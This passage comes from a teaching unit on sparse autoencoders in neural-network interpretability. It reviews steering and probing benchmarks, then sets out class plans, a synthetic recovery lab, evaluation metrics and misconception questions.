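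Basic ReLU SAEs trained on these sentences did well on sufficiency and necessity but much worse than the labelled dictionary on control. Gated SAEs, which use a separate step to decide which latents are active, came close to the labelled dictionary, and TopK SAEs came closer. Both did best when the researchers chose whichever latents suited each edit, regardless of what those latents seemed to mean. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text also did worse than those trained on the task.

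This is good evidence that SAE latents can give control over variables that a network uses, but it comes from a single task with rigid sentence patterns, and the best SAEs were trained on those same patterns. The method also requires researchers to know the relevant properties beforehand, so they can use it to check a dictionary on a familiar computation but not to validate latents that nobody has yet connected to one.

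### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Steering means changing activations to change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting concepts and at steering two Gemma models towards them. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the automatic labels of published SAEs. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that ignored the instruction scored zero however well it expressed the concept.

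The table gives averages over four layers. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
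| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The last row is the most useful for teaching because a linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst ways to steer. The toy atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) suggest one reason, which is that the best direction for detecting a feature need not be the best direction for increasing it. As in the superposition lesson, the probe (1, −0.75) detects the first feature perfectly. But adding that probe to an activation adds 1.56 times the first atom and subtracts 0.94 times the second, so it changes both features.

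Similarly, choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Detection was also fairly easy in this benchmark, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their automatic labels, which often describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on this point with better labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question by topic, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and layer, and set the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, the selected latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the earlier benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Randomly sampled latents with their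 original labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

Wu and colleagues tested a broad sample of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best matches they could find. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but someone who wants a particular concept may not find such a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen also took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which used other concepts and layers, rather than running LoRA on their own. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the concepts may have been easier. They argue that easier concepts cannot explain the whole gain, because SAEs nearly caught up with prompting at expressing the concept.

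Their most relevant result on use is that performance fell only modestly when they removed the selection step that favoured latents with a strong estimated effect on the model's output. Latents chosen mainly by when they are active could therefore still change what the model wrote. This is evidence that description and use often coincide for common, well-matched topics. It does not show that the model normally uses those latents, because the researchers set them to strengths chosen for their effect, and they describe steering as a form of controlled damage.

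### Probing for known concepts and searching for new ones

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on SAE latents and compared them with standard methods, including logistic regression on the activations. They focused on conditions where SAEs might have an advantage, such as scarce data or incorrect labels. Averaged over datasets, the SAE probes did worse than the standard methods in every condition. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but the researchers could not find a way to combine them with other methods that consistently improved results.

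*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the same researchers found a strong alternative. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar experience in 2025, when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes did better than SAEs, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent.

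These results support the advice of Lamsiyah and colleagues to start with a probe when the property is already known. They provide much less evidence about whether a network uses its SAE latents. A probe on the activations can draw on everything in x, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so it could outperform the SAE even if the network used every latent. Better results for SAEs would not have shown that the network uses the latents either. In the first toy network, for example, a probe can read Mary's place perfectly from the third coordinate, which the network ignores.

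One can also object that the experiments tested a broader assumption, that a classifier generalises better if it relies on a few meaningful concepts. That assumption might fail for any interpretable set of features. The objection is fair as a point about SAE theory, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a working detector.

Another defence of SAEs is that probing and steering are the wrong tasks, because the researcher supplies the concept in both. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 position paper, argues that SAEs are most valuable for discovering concepts the researcher has not already identified. Suggested uses include looking for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict health outcomes. A linear probe cannot do this by itself because it needs labels for a concept somebody has already named.

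This defence is plausible, and the negative results on known concepts do not refute it. But SAEs also need to be compared with strong baselines when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought SAEs were good at finding spurious correlations and faulty data, but then got similar results with simpler methods.

The test of a discovery also depends on what the researcher claims. If a latent suggests that a phrase in medical notes predicts an illness, the researcher can test that prediction on new notes, whether or not the language model uses the latent. If an auditor claims that a latent makes a model treat applicants unfairly, testing on new text is not enough. The auditor has to change the property that the latent seems to represent, keep the rest of the application fixed, and see whether the decision changes, then make the same change through the latent alone and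 compare the results.

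## Running and assessing the unit

Teaching all the preceding lessons would take several weeks, but most lecturers have one to three classes. Both plans below assume 80-minute classes and students who know vectors, inner products and matrix multiplication. The longer plan also requires students to know gradient descent and some Python.

### A single class

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Introduce a neuron that responds to unrelated things, then the equation x ≈ Dz |
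| 10–25 | Students compare image atoms with the Arabic-script latent, listing similarities and then differences |
| 25–45 | Students find codes by hand for the three atoms at 120 degrees |
| 45–60 | Derive the SAE encoder from one step of ISTA, using the two atoms with inner product 0.6 |
| 60–72 | Show that two seeds can give different dictionaries, and that two different networks can share one |
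| 72–80 | Each student answers one of the misconception questions below in writing |

Students should read the opening of *Towards Monosemanticity* beforehand. If time runs short, the lecturer should cut the derivation first and just state the encoder's formula, which takes two minutes. The lecturer should still keep the last 20 minutes, because without them students will probably leave expecting a unique dictionary. The plan leaves out the recovery theorems.

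### Three sessions with a lab

| Session | Reading | In class, with minutes | Cut first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A known dictionary | Olshausen and Field's 1996 *Nature* paper | Image atoms and their objective (20), codes by hand (25), the coherence proof (20), recovery with a random dictionary (15) | The proof, but not the result |
| 2. The SAE | The opening of *Toy Models of Superposition* | Five features in a pentagon (15), from ISTA to the encoder (20), first lab runs (35), written predictions (10) | The pentagon |
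| 3. What the dictionary means | Paulo and Belrose on random seeds | Lab results (30), the four identifiability questions (15), two networks with one dictionary (15), transfer task (20) | The identifiability questions |

Students finish the lab runs between the second and third sessions. They should write down their predictions before seeing any results, because almost any outcome looks obvious afterwards. A class with a fourth session can run the image-patch lab first.

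### A lab with planted atoms

The lab uses signals of dimension d = 20, a true dictionary of m = 40 atoms, and k = 2 active atoms per signal. The dictionary combines the 20 coordinate axes with the 20 waves of the discrete cosine transform, which SciPy can generate in one line. Its coherence μ is √(2/20), or 0.316, and (1 + 1/μ)/2 is 2.08, so by the coherence theorem every two-atom code is unique. Students should then rotate all 40 atoms by the same random rotation, so that an optimiser that treats each coordinate separately has no advantage on the axes. The rotation leaves the coherence unchanged. Random atoms would be a worse choice because 40 of them in 20 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.65, and the theorem would then cover only codes with one active atom.

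Each active coefficient is a random number between 1 and 2, and there is no noise. Every dataset has 20,000 training signals and 5,000 test signals.

- *Independent features.* Each signal combines two atoms chosen at random. There are 780 possible pairs, so each occurs about 26 times.
- *Two features that always occur together.* Two of the former axes appear only as a pair, with equal coefficients, in 5% of signals. All other signals combine two of the remaining 38 atoms. Every feature is still active in 5% of signals.
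- *A parent with three children.* All four are former axes. In 15% of signals the parent appears with one child, which has the same coefficient as the parent. In 5% the parent appears with an unrelated atom, and the rest combine two unrelated atoms.

The first dataset satisfies the conditions of the uniqueness theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, which requires only three signals per pair of atoms. Any method that reconstructs every signal exactly, using two atoms for each, has therefore found the true dictionary.

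The frequencies in the third dataset avoid a problem in Plascencia's experiment. The nested children in that experiment appeared in only one signal out of 1,024, so he could not separate the effects of nesting and rarity. In the third dataset, each child is active in 5% of signals and each unrelated feature in about 4.6%. The parent is active in 20%, so the lab also needs a control dataset with the same frequencies in which the parent and children appear only with unrelated atoms.

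Students compare iterative sparse coding with an SAE. Both minimise the non-negative objective from the ISTA derivation, including its factor of ½, with atoms of length 1, no offset b, and λ = 0.1. The sparse coder runs 200 steps of FISTA for each batch and then updates the dictionary, whereas the SAE computes its codes with a ReLU encoder. After training, students run FISTA on the SAE's dictionary. They train each method on each of the three datasets with five seeds, which change only the initial weights. This takes 30 training runs, and the control takes ten more.

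The sparse coder may leave some atoms permanently inactive, or "dead". In *Beyond SAEs*, plain sparse coding on Pythia-160M left 9,767 of 12,288 atoms dead. None were dead when the researchers refitted the selected coefficients without the penalty before each dictionary update. A class can add this step, but the two methods then no longer have exactly the same objective.

### Measuring recovery

*Reconstruction error* is the share of the test signals' squared length that the reconstruction misses. Even the true dictionary has an error of about 0.4%, because the penalty lowers each active coefficient by roughly 0.1. An SAE with a smaller error has not found better atoms than the true ones.

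*Matched cosine* compares the learned atoms with the true ones. Students compute all 1,600 cosine similarities and use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the atoms one to one. Korznikov and colleagues instead score each true feature by its nearest latent, which lets one merged atom count for two features. Students should keep the sign of the cosine, because the codes are non-negative and an atom that points the opposite way is therefore not a match. As a baseline, they should also match 40 random atoms to the true ones, and expect a score somewhat below 0.5.

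For *code correlation*, students take each of the same pairs and correlate the latent's activation with the true coefficient over the test signals. A latent that never fires scores zero.

*Agreement between seeds* applies the matching to the learned atoms of two runs. Five seeds give ten comparisons for each method and dataset.

Students may see "MCC" used for two of these measures in the literature. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use it for the correlation between codes, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it for the cosine similarity between atoms.

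### What to expect

Students can calculate what will happen with the second and third datasets if training finds the dictionary with the lowest L1 penalty. The two features that always occur together will merge into one atom midway between them. With the nested features, each child's atom will move halfway towards the parent, and the parent's latent will then be inactive whenever a child is present.

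| Latent | Cosine with its true atom | Correlation with its true coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pair | 0.71 | Close to 1 |
| Parent | 1 | About 0.46 |
| Each child | 0.71 | Close to 1 |

A wrong atom can therefore have an almost perfect code. A correct atom can also have a poor code, as with the parent, whose latent fires on only a quarter of the signals that contain the parent. The average cosine over all 40 atoms would still be 0.98 in the nested case, so students should plot every pair instead of reporting only the mean.

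If the paired features have independent coefficients instead of equal ones, the penalty favours the two wrong atoms from the identifiability lesson, each of which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with its nearest true atom.

Arithmetic does not predict how well the SAE will do on independent features, and published results differ. *Beyond SAEs* also used independent features, with 60 active on average in 768 dimensions. ReLU and TopK SAEs both had a matched cosine of 0.98 with 3,072 true atoms, but with 12,288 it was 0.37 for ReLU and 0.18 for TopK. The lab's dictionary is only twice as wide as its signals, which favours recovery, but Plascencia's SAEs failed with a dictionary only four times as wide.

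| Result | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine, low code correlation | The encoder misses codes that the dictionary allows | Run FISTA on the same dictionary |
| Low cosine, low error | Wrong atoms can reconstruct the data | Count the active latents |
| Low cosine, high agreement between seeds | The data or the penalty favours a wrong dictionary | Retrain without the co-occurrence |
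| Low cosine, low agreement | Training stops at different solutions, or several are equally good | Compare the final losses |
| High scores throughout | The method recovers these features under these conditions | Add noise or more active atoms |

*Beyond SAEs* shows why the first check works. With 3,072 atoms, solving for each code from scratch raised the ReLU SAE's code correlation from 0.83 to 0.98. With the poor TopK dictionary of 12,288 atoms, the correlation stayed at 0.02. The absorbed parent is an exception. The best code for the absorbed dictionary also leaves the parent's latent off, so FISTA will not restore it.

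Agreement between seeds needs the most careful interpretation. Across the artificial settings in *Beyond SAEs*, its correlation with true recovery was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes, but the features in those settings were all independent. In the lab's other two datasets, all five seeds could produce the same wrong atom.

Groups that finish early can start the sparse coder from the SAE's dictionary. In a problem with 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that starting from a TopK SAE's dictionary raised the code correlation from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. From a random start, the sparse coder began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to catch up.

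### Public code

The closest ready-made tool is the synthetic-data module of SAELens, a Python library for training SAEs. According to Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a small SAE trains on a CPU in under a minute. The module includes a helper for parent and child features, and it reports only the absolute values of matched cosines. It is still in beta, so a lecturer should pin the version before term.

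By default, the module switches each feature on with a chosen probability. With 40 features at 5% each, a signal has two active atoms on average, but about a third of the signals have more than two, which puts them outside the theorem's range. Students can supply a short function that replaces these codes with the lab's own. The module trains only SAEs, so students also need to write the FISTA loop or adapt the code that Barin-Pacela and colleagues have published. Plascencia's public code includes a nested generator and tests for merged and split features.

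For a larger project, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data with hierarchy, correlation and superposition. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The recommended training run uses 200 million samples, which is too many for a class, but students can download and analyse trained SAEs instead. The benchmark tests whether an SAE can find sparse linear features in data known to contain them, so a good score does not show that a language model has such features.

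### Questions that expose misconceptions

Olshausen and Field's 1996 model had no encoder and instead solved a new optimisation problem for every patch. To check that students understand this, an instructor can ask how many weights Olshausen and Field trained for 192 atoms on 16 × 16 patches, and how many more an SAE of the same size would have. They trained 192 × 256 = 49,152 weights, all in the dictionary. An SAE adds another 49,152 in its encoder, plus biases. Students who give twice the correct number for the 1996 model have probably assumed it had an encoder.

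*Low error does not guarantee correct atoms.* An instructor can ask students which SAE has found the true features more accurately, one that explains 84% of the variance or one that explains 78%. Students should answer that this cannot be determined from these figures. In Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, a matching-pursuit SAE explained 84% of the variance, but its F1 score for detecting when true features were active was 0.45. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, explained 78% and had an F1 score of 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

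Compressed sensing does not guarantee that a learned dictionary is correct. Suppose a group finds that its dictionary has a coherence of 0.2. The theorem covers codes with fewer than three atoms, so the group concludes that its atoms are right for k = 2. The instructor can ask what the group has proved. A good answer is that no signal has two different codes that each use at most two of these atoms. A wrong dictionary can have the same coherence, as with the rotated atoms in the recovery lesson.

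Students may believe that a larger SAE is truer to the network's own features. To test this, the instructor can describe a small dictionary with one latent for golden retrievers and a larger one with six, for features such as fur, tails and puppies, and ask which is closer to the network's features. Students should answer that size does not settle this, and ask whether the six latents reappear with other seeds and methods. The example comes from *Beyond SAEs*, where the paper's sparse coding method replaced one retriever atom with six when the dictionary grew fourfold, while ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same single atom. More latents can also help. In one of Plascencia's settings, doubling their number raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

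*A latent can be interpretable without the network using it.* The instructor can ask students to suppose that a latent fires on French text and that everyone agrees on its label, then to name a result that would be evidence against the network using it. One good answer is that translating the text while keeping its meaning changes the model's output, but making the same change through the latent alone has no effect. In that case, the latent does not carry the information the network uses. Finding more French text that activates the latent would test only its label.

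### A transfer task

If the classical framing is useful, students should be able to analyse a method they have not seen before. To test this, students get a one-page description of such a method in plain words and have 20 minutes to identify its signal, dictionary, sparsity rule, inference procedure and missing guarantee. Each answer earns up to two points. Two suitable methods are the transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, and the crosscoder, which uses one code for several layers or models.

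| | Transcoder | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The layer's output y, predicted from its input x | Activation vectors for the same token from several layers or models |
| Dictionary | Directions in the output space | For each latent, one atom in every layer or model |
| Sparsity rule | An L1 penalty or TopK | An L1 penalty weighted by the total length of a latent's atoms |
| Inference | One pass from x | One pass from all the vectors together |
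| Missing guarantee | That the encoder responds to what the layer responds to | That a shared latent represents the same feature everywhere |

The template does not fit the transcoder at the inference step. With an SAE, one can compare the encoder's code with the best sparse code for the same activation. With a transcoder, a sparse coding algorithm could find a code for the layer's output y, but only by using y itself, and that code would not explain how the layer computed y from its input x. The transcoder's encoder is therefore a hypothesis about the layer's computation rather than a fast approximation to a sparse coding algorithm.

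This hypothesis leaves open which encoder matches the layer. Suppose a layer has two on/off inputs and outputs a vector v only when both are on. A latent that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with v as its atom, predicts the output exactly. So does one that computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) with the same atom. The two transcoders have the same codes on all the data, but their encoder weights differ, so they can disagree on other inputs. If x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1, the first latent's value is 0.5 and the second's is 0. Even a theorem that guaranteed the dictionary and codes would therefore not determine the encoder.

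The crosscoder fits the template better, because stacking all the activation vectors gives one long signal and stacking each latent's atoms gives one long atom. A sparse coding algorithm can then find the codes as usual. The crosscoder differs from an ordinary SAE on the stacked signal in its penalty. If a feature appears with strength 1 in two models, the ordinary SAE's penalty is 1.41λ for one shared latent and 2λ for a separate latent in each model, which favours sharing. The version of the crosscoder that Anthropic introduced in 2024 adds up the lengths of the atoms, so the penalty is 2λ either way. Whether a latent is shared may therefore depend on the penalty as much as on the models.

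Shrinkage can also hide a shared feature. Suppose an on/off feature has a strength of 1 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, and λ = 0.3 with a squared error that has no factor of ½. Minimizing the loss lowers each strength by 0.15, stopping at zero, so the strengths become 0.85 and 0 and the feature appears to belong only to the first model. A student who remembers how the L1 penalty shrinks codes could predict this error, which is the kind of benefit the classical route is supposed to provide.

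### Comparing routes

A lecturer can compare the classical route with one that starts from toy models by randomly assigning students to the two routes, with the same teacher and equal time. Both groups first take a short test of linear algebra and machine learning. They then do the transfer task, with a glossary of its five terms so that the classical group has no advantage from vocabulary alone. Markers should not know which route a student took, and two of them should mark a sample independently. After the transfer task, the groups can swap lessons so that nobody misses half the unit.

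Markers should separately count unsupported claims, such as "the atoms must be the network's features". The classical group might identify the dictionary and inference procedure more accurately but also claim more certainty than the evidence allows, and a single total would hide that. A second test about a month later, on a different method, would show whether any advantage lasts.

One class is probably too small to settle the question. Alfieri and colleagues found an average effect of half a standard deviation for comparing cases. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the usual 5% level requires about 63 students per group. With 15 per group, the effect would have to be about twice as large. Lecturers could combine results from several years or universities if they keep the task and marking scheme the same. They could also randomise students within each class so that differences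 between teachers do not affect the comparison.
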